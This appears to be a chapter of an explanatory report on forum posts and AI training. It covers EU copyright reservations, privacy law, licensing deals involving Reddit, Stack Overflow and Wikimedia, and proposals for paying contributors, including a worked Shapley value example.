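### Europe's rule: allowed unless reserved

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), even for commercial purposes. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the rightholder must not have expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

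The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect reservations. The Act's recitals extend the copyright duty to any model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a voluntary code, which Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, which therefore carries some weight in Europe, though it has little legal force in the United States.

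Courts have been strict about the form of a reservation. A Dutch court held in 2024 that a publisher's robots.txt file, which named particular AI crawlers, did not reserve its rights against other firms. In December 2025 the appeals court in Hamburg rejected a claim by a photographer whose picture appeared in a dataset assembled by LAION, a German nonprofit. The photo agency's website had prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English, but the court found that software could not reliably read such a notice in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. A similar notice might count today, since language models can read it.

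The European Commission opened a consultation on AI and copyright on 29 September 2026, asking whether the rules need strengthening (European Commission, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*). In October, Creative Commons told the Commission that developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and to comply with rights reservations. The consultation closed on 3 November.

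### Who can reserve rights on a forum

Article 4 gives the right of reservation to the rightholder, who on most forums is the contributor, but only the platform can edit robots.txt. Contributors could add "no AI training" to each answer, but few crawlers would look for it, and the Hamburg ruling shows that relying on such a notice is risky. In practice, contributors depend on the platform to object for them.

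A platform may have enough authority to reserve rights in its contributors' posts. In the first ruling in the Hamburg case, in 2024, the court was prepared to let the photographer rely on the agency's notice, although he had kept his copyright. A forum's robots.txt file could work the same way if contributors accept it. An AI firm might still argue that a platform with only a non-exclusive licence to display posts can't reserve rights it doesn't hold.

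European platforms can also invoke the EU's database right, which belongs to companies that invest substantially in collecting or presenting data. Article 4 lets the owner reserve this right, so a German gardening forum could object on its own behalf if an AI firm copied a substantial part of its archive. Reddit and Stack Overflow probably could not, because the right protects only makers based in the EU.

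A platform's interests can also conflict with a contributor's. A contributor who wants AI models to learn from her answers can't cancel the platform's reservation for the copy on its site, though she can publish the text elsewhere. Article 4 doesn't help a contributor who objects to training if the platform has sold a licence, because the buyer then relies on the permission she gave the platform, not on the exception.

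### Like Company and chatbot answers

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, received its first case on generative AI from Hungary. The press publisher Like Company sued Google over Gemini's answers about its articles, including one on a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but need not. They usually rule some months later, so their judgment is still to come.

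Szpunar urged the Court not to answer the questions on training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). If the judges agree, European firms and forums will have to wait for another case to learn whether Article 4 covers training. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.

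Szpunar proposed that a chatbot company makes a publication available to the public if the publication's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to related questions and users can therefore do without the original entirely. Facts remain free for anyone to use. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had advised the Court to avoid broad conclusions because the facts of the case were so unclear.

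The test would help forums very little. It applies to a special right for press publishers, which discussion sites would not normally hold. Even if courts extended it to ordinary copyright, forums would gain little, because most of their answers are valuable for their solutions rather than their phrasing. A chatbot can reword a fix for a printer fault without copying anything recognisable, though its answer may save thousands of people a visit to the page.

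### Whether Creative Commons terms bind a model

Creative Commons conditions do not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. In Europe, if rights are reserved on a site such as Stack Overflow or Wikipedia, an AI firm can no longer use the Article 4 exception and has to rely on the Creative Commons licence. That licence allows commercial copying, so reserving rights would make its conditions matter without prohibiting training.

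Even then, a firm owes credit and share-alike only for what it shares with the public. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers shares only the chatbot's answers, but if it publishes the model's parameters, it shares the model too, and its duties then depend on whether the model contains the posts. Two European courts reached different results on that question in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

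If the Munich view prevailed, share-alike would mostly burden companies such as Mistral that let anyone download their models, and would barely affect those that keep their models private. That would be perverse, because many volunteers chose share-alike to keep knowledge open. Creative Commons prefers to ask for credit and openness as social norms, and in October it listed attribution as a matter of transparency under the AI Act. The official template for training summaries requests only the largest web domains a company scraped, so a summary might include Stack Overflow but not the people who wrote its answers.

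Credit requirements are more likely to apply to outputs. If a chatbot repeats a long answer word for word, the company is sharing the work and must credit the author unless an exception applies. It probably doesn't have to credit the author for a paraphrase. Programmers have sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI to enforce similar terms over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on open-source code. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed their claims about the removal of copyright notices, partly because Copilot's output was not identical to their code, but let them pursue a claim that the companies had broken the open-source licences.

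### Privacy law as a second route

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person, whether or not it is original or registered. A username can be enough to identify someone, particularly if the account has mentioned an employer, a town and an illness over the years. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymous data are not personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. An AI firm that strips usernames might rely on this ruling, but the posts themselves often reveal who wrote them.

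AI firms do not necessarily need consent under the GDPR. They usually claim a "legitimate interest", which requires them to show that the interest is real, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In a preliminary ruling after a quick review, the court refused, partly because the posts were already public, Meta had told users in advance, and users could object or make their posts private. In August another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed a similar request because it was not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

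The Cologne court's reasoning favours platforms over scrapers. Meta could notify its users and give them a form for objecting, but a company that copies a hobby forum through Common Crawl has no contact with its members. Someone who described her depression there in 2011 would hardly expect an AI firm to have the post, and she can't object if she never finds out. The GDPR normally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from other sources, but it excuses them when doing so would take disproportionate effort.

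As with Reddit's deletion notices, removing a post from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, though the company can block the model from mentioning a specific person. European regulators have disagreed on whether deletion rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that some models do contain personal data, depending on how easily someone can extract it, and that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. Contributors in the United States have much weaker rights because the country has no general federal privacy law and California's law excludes information that a person has made public.

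Privacy law could support participation on forums where people discuss illness, debt or divorce, but it does much less for Stack Overflow, because an AI firm can remove every name from a programming archive and keep all the knowledge that makes the archive valuable.

### Proposals to require consent

British copyright law already requires permission for commercial data mining, because its exception covers only non-commercial research. The government proposed an EU-style opt-out in December 2024. Among respondents to the consultation's online survey, 88% wanted AI firms to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. In the report that Parliament required by March 2026, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out and declined to change the law until it had better evidence. The existing rule covers only copying in the UK, so the photo agency Getty abandoned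 its main training claim against Stability AI during the London trial.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. It would let people sue a company for at least $1,000 if it used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. Because the bill covers unregistered works, it would remove the registration barrier that kept most works out of the Bartz settlement. It would also disregard consent that a service requires as a condition of use, if the data go beyond what the service needs. That provision could undo the clause in Reddit's user agreement that permits AI training.

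Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill in March 2026 that would declare that unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would not require consent, but it would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a company had trained on their work. The White House has said it considers training on copyrighted works lawful and wants the courts to decide. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

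Supporters of consent rules object that opt-outs place the work on those least able to do it. A volunteer who runs a model-railway forum has to learn the names of AI crawlers and keep a list of them current, while a contributor with posts on ten sites depends on ten administrators to opt out. Nobody can opt out for a forum whose owner has died. Creative Commons' proposed EU registry would help people who run websites, but few contributors would list each of their old posts.

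Opponents reply that consent rules would entrench the largest firms. Google can pay for Reddit's posts, and Meta can train on posts from its own services, but a university laboratory or a small company can do neither. Firms would also keep the advantage of models they trained before the rules took effect. Chhabria gave the best answer to the broader fear that copyright would halt AI. He reasoned that companies expecting billions or even trillions of dollars from these products would find a way to pay. That reasoning applies to OpenAI but not to the nonprofit EleutherAI, which gave its training dataset away.

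The reply is especially strong for forums because a firm can't ask millions of pseudonymous people individually for consent. If agreeing to a site's terms counts as consent, AI firms will buy that consent from the platforms, and contributors will have no more say than they have now. If it doesn't count, as under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, much of the old archive becomes unusable because nobody can reach the people who wrote it. Neither rule would affect Wikipedia much, since its editors have already given permission for commercial reuse. A workable consent rule would probably cover only new posts, let contributors choose at the time of writing, and bar platforms from requiring consent to post.

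## Licensing deals between platforms and AI firms

An AI firm that wants permission to use forum posts usually buys a data licence from the platform. The parties rarely publish these contracts, so outsiders learn about them mainly from announcements, court filings and reports to investors.

### What a data licence contains

The buyer usually gets an API that delivers each post with its date, votes and place in the discussion. A scraper would have to reconstruct this information from pages designed for human readers. The votes are also valuable because an AI firm can treat them as people's judgments of which answer is better.

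| Term | What the parties settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness and speed | How soon new posts reach the buyer, and how many it may request | Google gets Reddit posts as users write them |
| Permitted uses | Training, retrieval, search, or some of these | Reddit sells access for all three |
| Deletion | Whether the buyer must drop posts that users remove | Reddit sends its licensees deletion notices |
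| Attribution | Whether the buyer's product must name and link to the source | Stack Overflow asks for links to the most relevant posts |
| Security | Whether the buyer must stop others from copying the posts | Reddit claims that Google must do so |
| Term and exit | How long access lasts, and what happens to trained models afterwards | Stack Overflow requires former partners to retrain without its data |
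| Price | Cash, services, advertising or a mixture | OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit |

Google's 2024 deal with Reddit gave it a faster and more reliable supply of posts. Google denied that it needed Reddit's permission to train. When it announced the deal, it said the agreement did not change how it used public pages it could already crawl, including for training. A licence also protects a buyer against lawsuits over how it got the posts, which matters more now that Reddit is suing firms that did not pay.

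A contract can also require more than copyright law does. An AI firm probably doesn't have to credit an author under copyright law when its model paraphrases her answer, but a platform can require links as a condition of access, even if the model's wording differs from the author's. Only the platform can enforce that condition. A contributor whom ChatGPT fails to credit can't sue OpenAI under a contract she never signed, and she usually can't read the contract to learn what OpenAI promised.

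### Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI

Reddit signed its first large data licences in January 2024, two months before it went public. Its prospectus listed their total value as $203 million over terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. If Google signed for three years, its deal was worth about $180 million, leaving about $23 million for the other early buyers combined.

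OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit in May 2024 and did not disclose the price. It got access to Reddit's API so that its products could process and display Reddit posts, especially on recent topics. In return, it supplied AI models for Reddit's features and became an advertiser on the site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned a large stake in Reddit at the time. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal.

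Reddit does not report its data sales separately. It counts them under "other revenue", which "includes revenue from our data licensing business" (Reddit, *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The category also covers things like paid memberships, so its total is an upper limit on data sales. Other revenue was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, $39 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Reddit, 2026) and $43 million in the second, according to the July earnings call (Reddit, 2026). The latest figure, for July to September 2026, is $48 million, up 35% in a year, according to the company's letter to shareholders as reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

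Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue that quarter, so data sales made up at most 5.4%. Other revenue came to about $166 million over the four quarters to September, and Google's reported $60 million would be a little over a third of that.

On the July call, Huffman said buyers use the posts to train models, to teach models how to converse in later training, to support answers through retrieval, and as a search index. The last two uses need a continuing supply of posts, which gives buyers a reason to renew. He also said that Google and OpenAI were not the only customers and that more companies had become interested over the past year.

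### Stack Overflow's revenue and its empty forum

Stack Overflow sells its archive through OverflowAPI, which it launched in February 2024 with Google as the first announced customer. Google planned to show Stack Overflow answers inside Gemini for Google Cloud, its assistant for developers using its cloud services, and Stack Overflow agreed to use Google's cloud and AI tools. OpenAI signed in May 2024 and promised to credit Stack Overflow's community in ChatGPT. None of the companies disclosed a price.

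Prosus, a Dutch investment group, bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in 2021. Stack Overflow took in about $115 million in the year to March 2025 and lost about $22 million, compared with a loss of about $84 million two years earlier. Its losses shrank even though the number of new questions on the forum fell by 70% between 2022 and 2024.

Data licences explain only part of the improvement. Stack Overflow also sells a private version of its software to companies, and it laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023. Prosus does not publish the licensing revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from AI firms.

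The figures suggest that the company can do better even if the forum does not, at least for a few years. Stack Overflow can keep selling 18 years of answers and votes after people stop adding to them. How long that lasts depends on what buyers value. If they pay mainly for the archive, the company has little financial reason to revive the forum. If they pay mainly for new answers, the price should fall when contracts are renewed, because the forum gets fewer than 1,000 new questions a month and so has little new material to sell.

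### Why companies pay for Wikipedia

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, sells access to text that anyone may copy and reuse for free. It reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up 148% from $3.4 million the year before and equal to 4.0% of the Foundation's total revenue. Its 13 commercial customers included some that paid in kind and some on trial, so dividing the revenue by 13 would understate what a typical paying customer spends.

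It aimed to grow revenue by at least 10% in 2025–26, to about $9.1 million. The customer list has grown since the report's cut-off. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its partners, alongside Google, which signed in 2022.

These companies pay for work they would otherwise have to do themselves. Merged cells and irregular formatting in a Wikipedia table of election results can cause a program to assign a party's votes to the wrong candidate. Wikimedia Enterprise's *2025 Year in Review* describes a feed that delivers tables as clean data and attaches each citation to the passage it supports. The feed also scores passages on whether they lack a needed source and how reliable their existing sources are. A search company can use the scores to avoid repeating unsourced claims.

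AI firms also have reason to pay for fresher data and more reliable access. A free dump can be weeks old, so a chatbot relying on it alone could not tell users who won yesterday's election. Paying customers get high-volume access with contractual guarantees of service, while the limits that the Foundation put on its free APIs in 2026 slow down anyone who needs a lot of data.

This sale leaves the text open to everyone else, whereas Reddit's licences are worth more the harder it is to get the posts without one. MediaPost reports that Reddit also planned to retire its RSS feeds in November 2026. These feeds let people follow a community in a separate reading program. Readers who never copied anything for AI would lose this convenience so that AI firms have fewer ways to get the posts without paying.

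### Where the money goes

| | Reddit | Stack Overflow | Wikimedia Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue from data | At most $48 million a quarter | Not published | $8.3 million a year |
| Share of the owner's revenue | At most 5.4% | Not published | 4.0% |
| Who gets the surplus | Reddit and its shareholders | Prosus, which was still covering losses in 2025 | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Public commitment to spend it on contributors | None | A general promise to reinvest | None specific, though the Foundation exists to support the projects |

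Reddit's licence money goes into the company's general funds. On the July call, its finance chief said the priorities for spare cash were investing in the business, buying other companies, and repurchasing Reddit's shares. Reddit spent about $235 million on repurchases between April and June, more than its other revenue for the past year. Companies often return money to shareholders this way, and advertising supplied nearly all of the money Reddit used. But Reddit could evidently afford to spend more on its volunteers, even without AI firms' money.

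Some of Reddit's spending does benefit its moderators and developers. In late 2025 Huffman said that new moderation tools were running in more than 3,000 communities, which had 30% more active moderators on average. The tools may have helped, but active communities may also have adopted them sooner, and Reddit did not connect the spending to its data sales. The Next Web (2026) reports that Reddit also set up a $1 million programme, equal to about 2% of one quarter's "other revenue", to help developers move their apps and bots to its own developer platform. Developers need this help because Reddit is closing the API they use now.

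Wikimedia Enterprise spent $4.4 million in 2024–25, including $2.1 million on staff, about $480,000 on hosting and a 15% charge for the Wikimedia Foundation's overheads. It made a profit of nearly $3.9 million that year. Because of earlier losses, its total profit from January 2022 to June 2025 was only $646,000, about 0.3% of the Foundation's annual revenue.

The profit joins the rest of the Foundation's income, which pays for servers, software, legal work and grants to volunteer groups. No one can trace a particular grant to Google's subscription, but money that goes to the Foundation is more likely to help editors than money that goes to Reddit's shareholders. The service's operators also argue that donors no longer have to subsidise large companies' heavy use of the servers, which is a fair point even when the profit is small.

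None of the three sellers has publicly tied its licence revenue to whether people keep contributing. Reddit has come closest to trying. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Reddit wanted its next Google agreement to send it more visitors who might become contributors, and to set a price that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. Such a contract would make Google partly responsible for the forum's health, because it would have to send visitors as well as money. On the July call, Huffman described the aim of any new deal more broadly: "our goal is to maximize the value return to Reddit".

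### Whether links bring people back

Attribution is the licensing term most likely to help participation, because a reader who follows a link back to a community may stay to answer a question. However, there is little evidence that readers follow such links. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits.

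Reddit's search referrals fell in 2026 even though its licence with Google was in force and Google's AI summaries often drew on its discussions. According to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026), they declined by more than one million a week on average in October. Huffman blamed mainly AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, and claimed that AI Mode "does not drive traffic, not for us and not to anybody". This was his opinion, and Google had also lowered the ranking of Reddit's machine-translated pages.

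The study of Reddit communities found 12% more comments after AI Overviews appeared, which is a reason for some caution here. AI summaries might send fewer people to a discussion, but a larger share of them might have something to add. The number of logged-in and app users also kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, while total daily users stayed flat at 130.3 million. The losses were mainly among casual visitors, whose departure does not immediately reduce the number of people who write on a forum.

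To encourage participation, a licence could require more than links. For example, it could require an AI product to offer to post a user's question on the forum when it can't find a good answer, and to send the forum a minimum number of visitors. No announced deal includes either term, and AI firms would have reason to resist both because they want users to stay on their own products.

### The dispute with Google

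Google pays Reddit for a licence and also sends it many of its visitors, so Reddit can't bargain with it as it would with an ordinary customer. The licences of January 2024 run for two to three years, and on the July call an analyst referred to renewals early in 2027. In the weeks before the call, reports circulated that Reddit might let the Google deal lapse. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) describes Reddit debating whether $60 million a year still makes up for the traffic it loses to AI search. According to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, the motive is to stop Google from turning discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google.

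Google's payment to Reddit, which works out at $15 million a quarter, may be too small. According to Reddit's published figures, logged-in and app users bring in more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. The remaining visitors, many of whom arrive from search, therefore account for less than $170 million of its quarterly advertising revenue. If AI search removed about a tenth of that revenue, Reddit would lose as much as Google pays.

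Refusing to renew the licence might not bring those visitors back. Google said in 2024 that it could use public pages without it, and if it kept to that position, Reddit might have to leave Google's ordinary results to keep its posts out of the summaries. Huffman told analysts that training, search links and AI Overviews were "all independent decisions". Reddit would like to negotiate them separately, but Google has less reason to do so.

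Reddit's shares fell about 16% when the market opened after the July results, although revenue had risen 61%, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. Investors were worried about falling visits from Google as well as the licence, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the licence alone.

Reddit's other option is to rely less on search. It planned to test a version open only to logged-in users in at least one country outside the United States before the end of 2026. The company expects this to give it more control over access to its data but warns that the change could reduce its number of users.

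A Wikimedia Foundation policy from May 2025 limits Enterprise to 30% of the Foundation's revenue, so that most of the money continues to come from small donors. If the Foundation's other income stayed at about $200 million, Enterprise would reach the cap at roughly $85 million, ten times its present revenue. The Foundation also reviews paying customers for human rights risks and notifies its board before especially large or unusual contracts. But customers may stay anonymous, which makes it harder for editors to judge whether Enterprise is getting too close to any one of them.

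### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 March 2024, a week before Reddit's shares began trading, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to the company about its sale, licensing or sharing of users' posts for AI training. Reddit disclosed the letter to investors the next day. The company said it was not surprised by the FTC's interest, given how new the technology was, and did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice.

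The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers, even where no copyright is at stake. A month earlier, it had warned companies that quietly changing their terms to let them use people's data for AI could break the law. Reddit could reply that its user agreement had long let it share posts with others, but the FTC could still have asked whether Reddit had told users enough about what that sharing might include.

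The FTC's inquiry into Reddit could have had serious consequences. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC has announced no complaint, settlement or fine in Reddit's case. The inquiry was not public, and the FTC doesn't always announce when it closes one, so outsiders can't tell whether it cleared Reddit or just dropped the matter. Reddit has kept selling its data, and other platforms have no ruling to guide them.

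### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that it puts a price on content AI firms used to take for free. Now that Google pays Reddit for its posts, a company that copies them without paying finds it harder to claim that they have no market value. The price may also matter in the unsettled dispute over whether lost licence fees count against fair use.

Contracts also give platforms control that copyright law doesn't. A paying firm can agree to honour deletions, protect the posts and identify its crawlers. A firm that scrapes in disguise makes no such commitments. For someone who deletes a post about an illness, Reddit's deletion notices may be the most useful part of the arrangement. Reddit's rules for licensees, published in May 2024, also forbid using posts for purposes such as background checks or government surveillance. Users have to trust Reddit to enforce those rules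 because they have no right to inspect a buyer's systems.

The evidence that these deals reduce server load is weaker. Wikimedia Enterprise reports that its long-term contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping, but it gives no figure. The Wikimedia Foundation still had to tighten its rate limits in 2026, after Enterprise's most profitable year. Individual customers may well have stopped crawling, but other crawlers could have replaced them.

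Supporters could add that licensing gives a platform a financial reason to encourage new posts. Reddit's users added about a billion posts and comments between the first and second quarters of 2026. If all of Reddit's second-quarter "other" revenue had been payment for this new material, each post or comment would have earned the company about four cents. Advertising gives Reddit a much stronger reason to keep people talking, because each daily user brought in $6.18 that quarter. The licensing incentive could matter more for a platform with little advertising, such as a hobby forum, if it could find a buyer.

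### Who can sell, and who can buy

Most forums can't license their content to AI firms the way Reddit does. Reddit has 26 billion posts and comments, so even if all of its non-advertising revenue came from data, it would earn about 0.64 cents a year for each one. At that rate, a model-railway forum with a million posts would receive about $6,400 a year. That would probably cover its hosting but not a lawyer to negotiate with Google, and Google would have little reason to negotiate such a small contract. The forum's posts might be worth more than Reddit's to someone who wants to know about model railways, but AI firms buy in bulk and may already have its pages through Common Crawl.

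Licensing rewards platforms that were already large in 2024. It helps a small forum only if someone licenses the content of many forums together or if AI firms pay automatically for each page.

Licensing favours the largest buyers, as consent rules would, because a university laboratory can't pay $60 million a year. Huffman's remark that companies now want Reddit's data at different scales suggests that smaller packages may exist. Wikimedia Enterprise is better evidence that a seller can avoid the problem. It has a free tier, and its customers include Ecosia, a small search engine, and Pleias, a French start-up that trains models on openly licensed text. Wikimedia can offer free access because it mainly wants to recover its costs, whereas a listed company has to justify free access to its shareholders.

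Exclusive contracts would make matters worse by letting one AI firm keep a forum's knowledge from its rivals. Reddit and Stack Overflow have each licensed their content to both Google and OpenAI, so neither has an exclusive contract.

Licences also pay mostly for future use. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose links had at least three net upvotes. Reddit's users had in effect filtered the web for OpenAI five years before it signed a licence with Reddit. Neither company mentioned payment for that work when they announced the deal.

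Platforms have little power to make demands about posts that AI firms have already copied, since the platforms don't own the posts and the copying often took place before the platforms' terms mentioned AI. Stack Overflow's retraining clause covers only the data a firm got under the contract, not what the firm had already learned from the free archive.

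## Paying the contributors themselves

The people who wrote the posts that Reddit and Stack Overflow license to AI firms get no set share of the money. Economists and computer scientists were proposing ways to pay such contributors long before ChatGPT existed. Some would treat a post as work that earns a wage, while others would pay a dividend from AI firms' profits or organise contributors to bargain over terms.

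### Wages, dividends and unions

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that companies should treat data at least partly as the labour of the people who produce it, not simply as capital. In a shorter commentary for the Brookings Institution, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, they blame monopsony, a market in which a few buyers hold most of the power. Such buyers keep the price of data low and get less of it, and of lower quality, than they would if they paid. The remedies they suggest include more competition, legal ownership of data for users, a "minimum data wage", and data labour unions that could call strikes and certify the quality of members' data.

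Their examples are tagging a friend in a photo, giving instructions to the voice assistant Alexa and reviewing a barbershop. The argument fits forums less well. Stack Overflow's volunteers wrote and corrected millions of careful answers for free, so the lack of pay did not mean poor work there. The claim that people will produce more if they are paid also needs evidence, because many contributors were never working for money.

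A data dividend gives people a share of the profits from AI systems that used their data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019. Unlike a wage, it can reward posts people wrote years ago, which matters for Stack Overflow because most of its value lies in its archive. But paying for old answers helps the forum only if it leads people to write more now, perhaps because they expect the payments to continue or feel that the platform has treated them fairly.

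A dividend also requires many decisions that its supporters often skip. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists where the money comes from, who runs the scheme, which AI products count, which years it covers, whether people receive individual payments, and how to value each contribution. A government might tax AI firms but lack access to their models, so it couldn't pay people according to their effect on those models.

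Collective bargaining would leave such questions to negotiation. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from an old problem in economics: copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it can't recover their costs. AI makes this worse because it extracts more value from public information, and most of that value goes to companies with the capital to exploit that information.

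Vincent and colleagues propose that people pool their data with trusted intermediaries, which would negotiate over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Members would also have to block the ways AI firms could take the data without negotiating. In the United States, competition law is a serious obstacle, since independent sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to announce a safe harbour, a rule protecting such groups from prosecution. They concede that a cartel of data producers could also harm markets.

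A union of Reddit users would also have to bargain with Reddit before it could bargain with Google, because users have already given Reddit the right to sublicense their posts. Stack Overflow's and Wikipedia's contributors have released their work under a licence they can't withdraw. In both cases, a union could offer only future posts, and anyone outside it could keep answering questions for free. A union would have the strongest position on a specialist forum where a few dozen people write most of the answers and no one else knows the subject.

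### Withholding posts as leverage

Contributors can stop writing without a union or a new law. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the power that people have over companies whose technology depends on their data. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), add false or harmful material to it (data poisoning), or give it to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

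The effect of a group's size depends on its method. Models improve less with each additional piece of data, so a small strike against a company with a huge dataset barely affects its product. A small group can have more effect by giving its data to a start-up, which has little data and so gains a lot from each addition. Poisoning can also work on a small scale, since some experiments changed a model's behaviour by corrupting less than 1% of its training set. But it is deceptive, possibly illegal, and harmful to other users. If the company detects and removes the bad data, the poisoning has only the effect of a strike.

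A strike on a forum first hurts the people whose questions go unanswered. Contributors therefore have more leverage over a platform than over an AI firm. In June 2023, Stack Overflow moderators stopped closing questions and handling reports after the company restricted their removal of AI-written posts. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) report in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* that 125 moderators signed the strike letter and that the number of closed questions visibly dipped. The strike ended that August after negotiations. OpenAI was not a party to the dispute and could keep using the site's archive throughout.

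The much larger fall in posting since 2022 has deprived AI firms of new answers, but it has not worked like a strike. Most of the people who left were not making a demand, and no one can promise an AI firm that they will return if it pays.

### Dividing a shared sum

Suppose an AI firm pays $900 for answers that three people wrote on a programming forum. The simplest division is $300 each. This requires no access to the firm's model, but someone who wrote one line gets as much as someone who wrote a thousand answers. If registering an account is enough to qualify, people will register several.

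The forum could instead pay by votes. If Ana's answer has 20 votes, Bo's 60 and Cy's 10, they would receive $200, $600 and $100. Platforms already record votes, which reflect what readers found useful. But paying by votes also favours early answers to common questions and leaves out people who remove spam or improve someone else's wording. On Wikipedia, where many people write one article together, the equivalent would be paying by number of edits, which favours people who make many tiny ones.

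The third method bases payment on each answer's effect on the model. Suppose the firm trains its model on every possible combination of the three answers and measures how many points each combination adds to the model's score on a programming test.

| Answers used in training | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ana's | 6 |
| Bo's | 4 |
| Cy's | 3 |
| Ana's and Bo's | 6 |
| Ana's and Cy's | 9 |
| Bo's and Cy's | 7 |
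| All three | 9 |

Bo's answer repeats part of Ana's, so it adds nothing if the model already has hers. Cy writes about something else and always adds 3 points. One way to measure each person's effect is to remove their answer and see how far the score falls. It falls by 2 points without Ana's answer, by none without Bo's and by 3 without Cy's. These add up to only 5 of the 9 points, because the method credits neither Ana nor Bo with the 4 points that either of their answers could supply.

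The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this problem by averaging over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. For contributor *i* among *n* people, it is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

S is any group that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of people in it, and v is the score of a model trained on that group's answers. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one, whose score is zero. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when *i*'s answers are added to the group's.

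Ana arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 6 points. In a sixth of them she arrives after only Bo and adds 2, and in another sixth she arrives after only Cy and adds 6. In the remaining third she arrives last and adds 2. Her Shapley value is therefore (1/3 × 6) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 4. The same calculation gives Bo 2 and Cy 3, and the three values add up to the full 9 points.

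| Method | Ana | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Votes | $200 | $600 | $100 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $200 | $300 |

The Shapley value is appealing because it gives the same amount to two people whose answers have the same effect, and nothing to someone whose answer never helps. But the amounts depend on the test. If the firm had tested the model on Latin grammar, all three programmers would probably have earned nothing.

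### Why no one can calculate exact shares

With three contributors, the firm has to train seven models. The number of groups doubles with each additional contributor, so 30 contributors would require more than a billion training runs, and Stack Overflow has millions of contributors. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the work, but each sample still requires several models. Even removing one post at a time would take one training run per post, which Vincent and colleagues call computationally intractable for complex models and large datasets. A single answer's effect on a large model is also likely to be smaller than the random variation between two training runs on identical data.

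Researchers therefore estimate how a model's error would change without a given example. One method, influence functions, uses the gradients used in training, which show how each parameter affects the error. The exact version also requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

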